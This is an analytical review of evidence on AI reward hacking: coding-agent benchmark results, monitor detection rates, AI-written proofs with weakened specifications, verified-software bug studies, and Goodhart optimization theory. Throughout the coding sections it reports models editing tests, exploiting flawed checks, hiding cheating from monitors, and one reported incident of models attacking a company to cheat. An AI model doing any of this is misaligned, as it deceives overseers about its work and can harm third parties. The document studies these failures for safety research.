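The rows compare different models, and the columns show the effect of having the same model work harder. For the Opus models, the fall mostly grows with newer models and with more effort, though unevenly. Opus 4.8 was also a better programmer than Opus 4.6, scoring 82.0% against 76.1% at maximum effort with the fixes out of reach. Jain notes that the GPT models didn't show the same escalation, but GPT-5.5 was about as good as GPT-5.4 on the restricted test, so we can learn little about the effect of capability from comparing them.

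Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, doesn't fit the pattern. When the models couldn't access the fixes, it scored only 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro, against 73.0% for Opus 4.8, yet its score fell more than Opus 4.8's, by 20.7 points. The restrictions may also have blocked honest uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, so the falls could overstate how much the models cheated.

*SpecBench*, by contrast, reports more reward hacking by less capable models. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system kernel. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check the same features in combination. *SpecBench* counts the gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking. Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, failed more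 of the hidden ones.

However, a weak programmer can write parts that work separately but fail together without trying to cheat. Some of the stronger models' advantage in *SpecBench* therefore probably reflects greater skill rather than less cheating. *ImpossibleBench* can make capable models look worse than they are, and *SpecBench* can make them look better, which may explain some of the disagreement.

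Larger models also hacked less in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, although these were not coding agents. The researchers trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, with a reward that strongly favoured refusal. An AI judge classified 42.6% of outputs as hacking for the model with 2 billion parameters, 19.1% for the 8-billion model and 18.3% for the 32-billion model. The largest model still did worse than before this training in 54.9% of comparisons. A reward that also checked answers against a reference cut the largest model's hacking rate to 11.9% and improved average quality at every size.

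In Beigi and colleagues' programming experiments, by contrast, larger models trained on a flawed reward began to reason explicitly about that reward and how to satisfy it. The effect of scale may depend on how much skill a shortcut requires. Any model can refuse a question, so extra capability mainly helps with the honest alternative, but a small model may be unable to exploit a loophole in a test. Neither study varied the difficulty of the shortcut to test this explanation.

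In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reviewed much of this evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Rogero concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they hack more often is mixed. Rogero notes that Cursor's GPT results and Zhong and colleagues' Claude results are exceptions to the upward trend in those studies. Each exception involves one company's family of models, as one would expect if training matters as well as capability.

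### How far rates differ among recent models

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which used an AI monitor to review five models' attempts at cybersecurity tasks. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models didn't try more often. AISI attributes much of the variation to training methods. Its figures are lower bounds because the monitor can miss attempts.

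*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to separating skill from cheating. It gives agents realistic tasks that they can complete either honestly or by taking shortcuts. It grades the result separately from the method, so a run can be both correct and a cheat. The hard versions of the tasks take longer to complete honestly but offer the same shortcuts. The table shows eight of the 13 models.

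| Model | Success (%) | Cheating, standard tasks (%) | Cheating, hard tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Capability doesn't explain this ranking well. The four most successful models were Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's o3 and o1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the standard tasks, the two Claude models never cheated, while o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs and o1 in 6.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating is about 0.26, which is weak and could easily be due to chance with so few models.

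### What else affects the rates

Task difficulty clearly affects cheating. All 13 models Thaman tested cheated more on the hard tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The increases for the two newest Claude models are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across models is strong. In *SpecBench*, the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by at least about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

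This biases any comparison on a fixed set of tasks. The same tasks are easier for a more capable model, which should lower its cheating rate. But people give more capable models harder work, on which they may cheat as often as their predecessors did, or more. To test the effect of capability, researchers would need to compare models both on the same tasks and on tasks equally hard for each model.

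The evaluation organisation METR has found very different rates of cheating on different tasks. The 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that METR found o3 tried to hack the reward in 1 to 2% of attempts on two sets of tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

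Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one METR benchmark. In Jain's analysis, the same model's score barely changed when it could not access the known fixes. A model's cheating rate on one test can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

The best evidence on how training affects cheating comes from two models in Thaman's study, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They started from the same base model, but V3's later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0 to 18.5%). Because the rest of their later training also differed, Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero succeeded only slightly more often than V3, so greater capability probably doesn't explain such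 a large difference.

Instructions can matter even more, though their effect varies by model and task. In the LiveCodeBench version of *ImpossibleBench*, a strict prompt to stop and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated at a rate of 33% under the same prompt. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 66% with a loose prompt and 54% with a strict one. When Zhong and colleagues also gave the agents a way to stop and ask for human help, the rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

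*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) also combined a written policy with a way to report problems. Across eight models, cheating fell from 23.6% to 5.3%, and it stopped in all but two, both from the Gemini family. One of those two cheated more with only the policy or only the reporting channel than with neither.

In other tests, instructions did little to reduce cheating. Rogero cites METR tests from 2025 in which 80% of runs involved reward hacking under the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when METR added a request not to cheat, and 95% when METR asked the model to use methods the task's designer probably intended. The differences between these rates may partly be noise, but the results show that a plain request isn't always enough.

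The effect of a model's awareness of being tested is harder to determine. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, but recognition can also encourage cheating. Jain describes an agent that inferred that a bug was old and already fixed, then looked for the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which also tests models for safety, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. This doesn't establish that the newer model recognized tests less often, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

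For this reason, a low detected rate isn't always reassuring. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. But METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse problems. METR might be more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

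Cheating also distorts the measure of capability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. On a graph of cheating against time horizon, the model's position would depend heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

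The MMLU score in *SpecBench* doesn't have this problem, but it measures exam performance rather than skill at building software. A single score also combines abilities that may have opposite effects on cheating. A model that is better at honest programming has less need for shortcuts, but if it is also better at finding weaknesses in a test, it has more shortcuts available.

### Ability and propensity

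Propensity is how often a system uses an exploit it can find. It can fall while the ability to find exploits rises, so a more capable model can cheat less. Suppose an older model can find an exploit in 20% of its tasks and uses it in half of those, so it cheats in 10% of tasks. A newer model can find an exploit in 60% of its tasks but uses it in only 5% of those, so it cheats in 3%. If harder tasks or different instructions made the newer model use exploits half the time it could find them, its rate would rise to 30%.

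Beigi and colleagues found evidence that a model's tendency to cheat can fall while its ability to cheat stays about the same. They showed known cheating solutions to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and measured how often it could recognize that a solution failed the real task, predict that the flawed tests would accept it, and explain why. The model did all three for about 74% of the solutions, and it was cheating in about 40% of its own attempts.

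The researchers then switched to a reward based on complete tests. Cheating fell to 3%, but the model's underlying ability to cheat was almost intact, and it could still explain about 73% of the exploits. When they brought back the flawed reward after 80 training steps, the model was cheating in a quarter of its attempts within 22 steps, compared with 164 originally.

The newer Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* and Thaman's benchmark cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were probably at least as good at finding exploits, though neither study measured that ability separately. They may therefore illustrate the more favourable case, in which models become more able to cheat but less inclined to do it. A lower rate in one generation need not last, since the rate later rose from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 in Jain's analysis.

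A model may also understand that a shortcut is invalid and use it anyway. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted optional shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged that 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents involved reward hacking. Agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid, so better understanding of the task would not by itself have prevented those cases. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points.

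Restricting opportunities to cheat can reduce cheating even if models remain as inclined to cheat. When Thaman tightened the checks and limited which files agents could reach, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, and agents completed almost as many tasks. Thaman expects diminishing returns from such measures as models learn to find subtler exploits.

### Elaborate methods and harm

There is more agreement that cheating has become more elaborate, but the evidence is mostly a collection of striking cases. The 2025 essay on sophisticated hacks argues that earlier systems usually found exploits by chance, while recent models often reason about how someone will grade their work and then choose a multi-step exploit. It adds that many of these exploits would have been too difficult for any model before 2024. METR, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, judged that agents often cheated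 on its hardest tasks in ways that humans would not consider. Researchers are more likely to notice and describe unusual cases, and nobody has measured how elaborate the cheating is on a common scale across generations of models.

Zhong and colleagues partly measured variety by sorting successful cheating on one set of SWE-bench tasks into four types. GPT-5 and o3 each used every type in more than 14% of cases, while the Claude models used a single type more than 79% of the time. These models cheated at fairly similar rates, so the rates alone don't show the difference in how broadly they searched for ways to cheat. Blocking each model's most common type would have done more to stop the Claude models than GPT-5 or o3.

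Harm depends partly on whether anyone notices the cheating. In the same study, AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42 to 65% on the larger projects. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of cheating runs by models whose reasoning was visible, so a monitor that looked only for such statements would miss the other 28%. AISI found that models, when asked about their cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time.

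None of these benchmarks measures how much damage the cheating would do in ordinary use. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which the research organisation Transluce looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce classed the behaviour as severe in nearly 2% of sessions, but this figure doesn't show whether more capable models caused more harm. AISI argues that harm could grow even at a constant cheating rate, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. In a cheating rate, a copied answer counts the same as the July 2026 incident in which, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

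## Formally verified software: where errors remained after the proof

A coding agent can cheat automated tests because the tests check only some of a program's possible inputs. Formal verification leaves much less room for such cheating. Developers write down what the program must do, prove mathematically that it does so for every permitted input, and have a computer check each step of the proof. If the proof and its assumptions are right, even an optimizer that tries billions of permitted inputs will never find one that makes the program violate its specification.

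Verified software is therefore good evidence of how well a verified bound withstands a determined search. In this section, "dose" means search effort, or how hard people or machines have tried to make the software fail.

### What a proof covers and assumes

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides a specification into the properties a system must have and the assumptions about its surroundings, such as the network and the file system. The properties are the safety specification, and the assumptions are part of the world model. The proof's guarantee also depends on the tools that check the proof and on the libraries, operating system and hardware that run the program. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

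Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of names, but specifies only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. Requiring the output to contain the same names as the input rules out this program. But if the proof assumes there will always be enough memory, a program that meets the stricter specification can still crash when the computer runs out.

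Even so, a proof covers far more than Europe's old car test did, because it applies to every case its assumptions allow.

### Random tests of C compilers

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, so a bug in the compiler can make even a correct program go wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe a three-year search for such bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler used for that version was probably wrong. Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, because compilers can legitimately handle those operations differently.

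Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The researchers found both kinds of error in each commercial compiler within a few hours. Of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, a major open-source compiler, the developers gave 25 the highest priority, meaning they had to fix them before the next release.

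CompCert, one of the 11 compilers tested with Csmith, had a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. The proof covered the middle end, which optimizes the program, but not all of the front end, which reads the C code. Csmith found six bugs in the unverified part of the front end that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. In one case, the compiled program evaluated a comparison to 0 when the correct result was 1.

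Two more bugs came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. The processor has only 16 bits for a certain number in an instruction, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert sometimes produced numbers that didn't fit. The bugs did little damage because the assembler, which handles the next step, rejected these numbers. The missing limit is still a clear example of an omitted variable in a world model, and it was missed even though processors come with precise documentation.

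Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle end of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could find no mistranslations with Csmith, even after about six years of processor time.

This is strong evidence for the proof, since Csmith was tuned to find bugs in exactly that part of a compiler. However, its test programs did not use text strings, recursion or numbers with decimal points, so the search missed large parts of the language.

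Ordinary testing also helped. In an experiment with a million random programs generated by Csmith, the rate of wrong code from LLVM, another open-source compiler, fell from 0.03% in version 2.7 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. But LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found, so the rate may have fallen less on programs that people write.

### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

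A proof about software that depends on networks and disks needs more assumptions about the software's surroundings than a proof about a compiler does. Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages arrive late or out of order. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the developers had proved theirs correct.

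Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including protocol errors, by reading the code and simulating network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shim layer (code that connects the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
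| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible software libraries could let an incorrect program pass |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program was true by construction, so it could never detect an error |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the software ran in. For example, Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers sent updates in a way that could lose or duplicate messages. If one message was lost, users of one server might never see an update. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

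One crash occurred in code that the tools had generated from a verified program. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server used up a limited area of memory while listing the missed requests. The proof was still valid because it didn't cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues grouped the bug with those around the shim layer.

That is reasonable, but it makes the absence of errors inside the proof partly a matter of definition. If a proof is valid, any failure must come from something it assumed or left out. The places where the assumptions failed are more informative. The bugs were in interfaces that typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on.

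People may also disagree about what a proof was supposed to cover. IronFleet's servers recognize duplicate requests, so a request that arrives twice takes effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification didn't require the feature, and that it wasn't part of the property they meant to prove. Fonseca and colleagues count the omission as a bug because many applications would return wrong results without the feature.

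A useful way to test a specification is to remove an important feature from the program and check whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes automatically, and they also built tests for the shim layer and the verification tools. Together, the tool and the tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Three prototypes are a small sample, and the study excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so it can't show how often those parts fail. But Fonseca and colleagues also looked at known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found many protocol errors, even in mature systems. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented a common and serious kind of error.

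### When AI writes the specification and the proof

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an excellent job for language models because their mistakes don't matter. A checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model must try again. The checker is small and itself verified, so Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible for an invalid proof to pass.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In 2026, Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a proof of something false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions this bug but still describes a Lean check as important evidence, provided that someone runs further tests when an AI wrote the code.

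Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. An AI that can choose what to prove can do this without fooling the checker. The completed proof is then a proxy for correct software, and a weak specification leaves out part of the goal.

In one example from FaithformBench, a benchmark that tests whether models translate mathematical statements faithfully into formal language, a model had to translate the claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. The claim is false, because 3^(*x* + 2) would be 9 × 5 = 45. But the model's translation specified that *x* was a natural number (a non-negative whole number). No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. All the specialized translation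 models in the study made silent corrections of this kind, and the models that were best at translating true statements did so most.

Formal models of existing software can be wrong in a similar way. When researchers asked Claude, as part of a benchmark, to model how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the general description in the paper that introduced the underlying protocol. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Leading AI models in that benchmark wrote specifications with nearly perfect syntax but scored only about 46% on matching the code.

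Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics were formally acceptable 89.5% of the time but faithful only 60.5% of the time. Another study they cite found that AI-written specifications for programs sometimes accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research, describes a more encouraging 2026 evaluation in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of programming problems. A stricter scoring method also accepted 81.3%, so an error rate for specifications depends heavily on who decides what counts as correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, which gives them a commercial reason to stress the need for careful specifications, though their examples are specific and easy to check.

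These rates don't show how often models deliberately exploit a weak specification to avoid hard work. Many of the failures may be honest mistakes. A developer who trusts the proof is misled either way, but the remedy may differ. Better training could reduce mistakes, while a model that looks for easy statements to prove should not be allowed to choose what it proves.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe using Google DeepMind's system of the same name to prove security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. One agent wrote the specification under human guidance, and other agents then wrote the proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the approved specification, so the proving agents couldn't succeed by changing what they had to prove.

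The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People who trust Lean need to review only those 26,000 lines, about 0.4% of the length of the proof. That is still a lot to read, and a mistake in them could invalidate any proof that depends on it.

When software already exists, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating it into a formal model by fixed rules instead of asking an AI to interpret it. If someone finds an error in a rule, they can correct every translation that used it. An easier check is to run the program and its model on the same generated inputs and compare the results, much as Yang and colleagues compared compilers. This catches some mistakes but can't prove that the two are equivalent.

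AI can also search for failures after a proof is complete. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an account of an experiment in which a tester used Claude to put a verified program through 105 million runs. The search found no memory errors in the application code, but it did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that a compiled Lean program needs.

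### The 123-library project

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a much larger effort with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. They already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

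The project turned these tests into statements about all inputs under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. The proofs showed that the test program would exit normally on any such input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote them in a few weeks, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them.

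The proofs cover the compiled instructions, so a compiler bug like those Yang and colleagues found can't invalidate them. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One of the bugs could make libexpat, a library for reading data files, write beyond its allocated memory. Claude prepared fixes for the bugs it found.

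The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other ways of using the libraries. Claude could not prove the desired property for some programs it attempted. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those too, along with components the proofs rely on, and has invited others to check the work.

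The processor matters because the same library compiles to different instructions for another kind of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V, are also notably harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's report, Leip's team announced what it believes to be the first published proof covering the whole behaviour of a standard kind of x86 program on Linux.

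The absence of crashes is also a fairly weak specification. A library that returned wrong answers without crashing would often satisfy it, unless one of the program's internal checks detected the error. This matters more when an AI can change the code, because an easy way to stop a program crashing is to make it do less. There is no evidence that Claude did this, but a no-crash proof alone would not reveal it. OpenNET reports that Claude proved a stronger property of zlib, the compression software in the Linux kernel, namely that the code follows its published standard.

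### Where a stronger search would push

If a proof's assumptions hold, an optimizer that searches harder still won't find an outcome the proof rules out, so harm within the proof's scope should not increase with more search. The compiler tests and the 105 million runs fit this. An optimizer that still gains from breaking the rules would have to use something the proof omits or assumes, such as a network fault or a vague specification.

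None of these searches measured how steeply failures outside what was proved would increase with the capability of whoever is looking for them. Csmith generated programs at random, and Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs to report rather than exploit. A capable AI system with something to gain could study the proofs' assumptions and attack the weakest one, so it might find more errors than these testers did, even if every proof remained valid.

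Software is also unusually easy to bound. Engineers design processors to follow written rules, and a program given the same input under the same conditions normally does the same thing. Engineers can therefore easily compare a model with the real system millions of times. They can also state some harms exactly, such as writing outside a block of memory.

A hospital has no such manual, and its managers can't rerun a patient's treatment to check a model's prediction. The ACCORD researchers measured thousands of patients closely and still couldn't identify what had caused the extra deaths. Power grid equipment follows well-understood physical laws, but the grid's behaviour also depends on weather, ageing parts and millions of customers, none of which has a complete specification.

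## What carries over from people to AI systems and what does not

The human cases varied in the strength of treatment or the stakes, but nobody made the people involved better at finding new ways to raise a number. That ability does improve from one AI model to the next.

| Case | What varied | New strategies? | Did harm grow? | What limited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood sugar targets | Strength of treatment | No | Yes in ACCORD, no in ADVANCE | A committee that monitored deaths |
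| Anaemia targets | Strength of treatment | No | Cardiovascular events probably rose; deaths unclear | The American regulator dropped its target range |
| Chicago school tests | Penalties for schools and pupils | A few simple ones | Cheating rose in weak classes; overall effect on children unclear | Retests exposed false gains |
| English emergency departments | Fines and managers' jobs | Yes, such as placeholder admissions | No, deaths seem to have fallen | Perhaps that staff had to move real patients |
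| European car test | Fines and taxes | Yes, many | The gap grew, though cars still became cleaner | A new test, years later |
| Simulated agents | Capability | Yes | In five of nine tasks | A penalty for straying from a trusted policy |
| Coding agents | Capability, along with training | Yes | Studies disagree about frequency | Training, instructions and restricted access |
| Verified software | Search effort | Only outside the proof | Not within the proof's scope | The proof, while its assumptions held |

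The best-controlled evidence comes from the cases least like AI. In the medical trials, researchers randomized the dose, but doctors weren't looking for new strategies. Carmakers' engineers found many new strategies, but the pressure reached every carmaker at about the same time, so there was no comparison group under less pressure. Only the simulator experiments made the optimizer more capable while holding the proxy fixed, and their agents were tiny by current standards.

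### Direction: exaggerated progress is more predictable than harm

When people optimize a proxy, it can start to overstate progress, or the outcome it is meant to track can get worse. Overstated progress is the more regular finding. Chicago's high-stakes test scores rose without a matching rise on the low-stakes test, and official car emissions fell more than twice as far as real ones in the decade after 2007. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle was more than 20 times as high if cheating counted as success instead of failure.

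Harm to the goal is much less consistent. More patients died under ACCORD's stricter target, but not under ADVANCE's. England's target seems to have saved lives despite the gaming, and European cars became cleaner, though by less than certified. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, the true reward did not fall in four of the nine tasks as the models grew, even though the researchers had built flaws into the rewards.

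If a capable AI system can raise its score without doing the task better, the score will therefore probably overstate how well it is doing. Whether people end up worse off depends on which shortcuts exist, what they damage and who is checking.

### Slope: no common scale

The gap for European cars widened about three times as fast after 2007 as before. This is the closest thing to a measured slope in the human cases, but it cannot be converted into harm per extra unit of AI capability.

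Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known attempt to measure such a curve in AI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, though it is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from the GPT-3 generation. They studied reward models, which are neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements were expensive, so one large reward model supplied the "true" score, and smaller ones trained on comparisons it had labelled served as proxies. They measured optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far a model's answers have moved from where they started. When they generated *n* answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the true score followed *d*(*α* − *βd*). Under reinforcement learning it followed *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*). In both formulas *α* governs the early gains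 and *β* how quickly they erode, so the true score rises, peaks and falls. They chose the first formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that a larger model need not over-optimize more, though they compared only two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

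Reinforcement learning had to move the model much further than picking the best of several answers did to produce the same gain or the same loss, so Gao and colleagues warn against using *d*, the distance moved, to compare the two methods. If *d* can't be used to compare two ways of optimizing the same language model, there is little hope of converting fines per gram of CO2 into model size.

### Threshold: what mild pressure can't reveal

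Suppose a proxy score is the sum of the goal and an error. If the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then Gao and colleagues' formula for this situation implies that selecting options with higher scores always improves the goal, but on average by only half as much as the score rises. An option that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better on average, and one that scores 8 points above average is 4 points better.

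Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent in 2025. Under their formula, if both still follow bell curves and vary equally, each extra point of proxy still raises the goal by half a point on average, because any covariance contributes equally to the goal's and the error's shares of the score. The rate can turn negative if the error varies more than the goal and tends to be large where the goal is poor, but their theorem excludes this case. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of proxy lowers the goal by a quarter of a point on average. The relationship is still a straight line, so even slight optimization would show that raising the proxy lowers the goal.

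Weak optimization is much less informative about the effects of strong optimization when errors are occasionally enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how the goal behaves under several assumptions. In the table, a power law is a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The goal and the error are independent in every row except the last.

| Goal | Error | Average goal value as selection gets stricter |
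| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Rises, then falls |
| Zero at best, with no lower limit | Power law, with the thickest tail where the goal is worst | Eventually falls without limit |

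The gain vanishes in the third row because an extremely high score almost always comes from one giant error. If errors are independent of the goal, a giant error is equally likely on good and bad options, so the selected options are no better than average. In the last row, giant errors are most common among the worst options, so strict selection picks those, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes more generally that optimization remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and gets progressively worse as the error's tail becomes heavier.

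Even when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99, how strictly somebody can select on the proxy before it stops helping depends on how the errors are distributed. With bell-curve errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation implies that the proxy stays informative until somebody selects about the best one in 50 billion options. With power-law errors, they suggest that selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. But in one of their examples, where the goal and the error both follow power laws, the problem appears only when somebody selects about the top one in four million.

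An invented example shows why a small trial misses this. The bell curves are equal, as before, but one option in a million exploits a bug that gives it a score of 20 whatever its real value. An organisation that picks the best of 1,000 options has a 0.1% chance of encountering the bug, and usually gets an option about 2.3 standard deviations better than average. A system that picks the best of ten million will almost certainly choose an option that exploits the bug, and that option will be no better than average. If exploiting the bug also causes damage, the result will be worse than choosing at random. The organisation's record would be accurate for the organisation but contain no information about the bug.

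El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the algorithm recommends. The proxy was correct except that it underestimated this shift, and its correlation with the goal was 0.8. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the highest score on the goal was 56,539, but the algorithm that the proxy ranked highest scored 986 on the goal.

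Real errors don't have to be this extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with few extreme values. But light tails don't ensure that selecting on the proxy improves the goal if the error depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the proxy is exact for very good and very bad options but has large errors for mediocre ones. Mediocre options are common, so they fill the top of the ranking, and the average goal value stays within one standard deviation of the mean no matter how strict the selection is. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and goal explains why the true score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

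A threshold from a human case therefore doesn't carry over to AI, and neither does the absence of one.

### Search breadth and the cost of trying

A Chicago teacher knew a handful of ways to raise a class's scores, and Europe's carmakers developed their methods over many years. An AI agent may compare far more options. In the model above, that means selecting a smaller fraction of them and reaching further into the tail. The same search can also find honest solutions that nobody had thought of, which is largely why people want capable systems.

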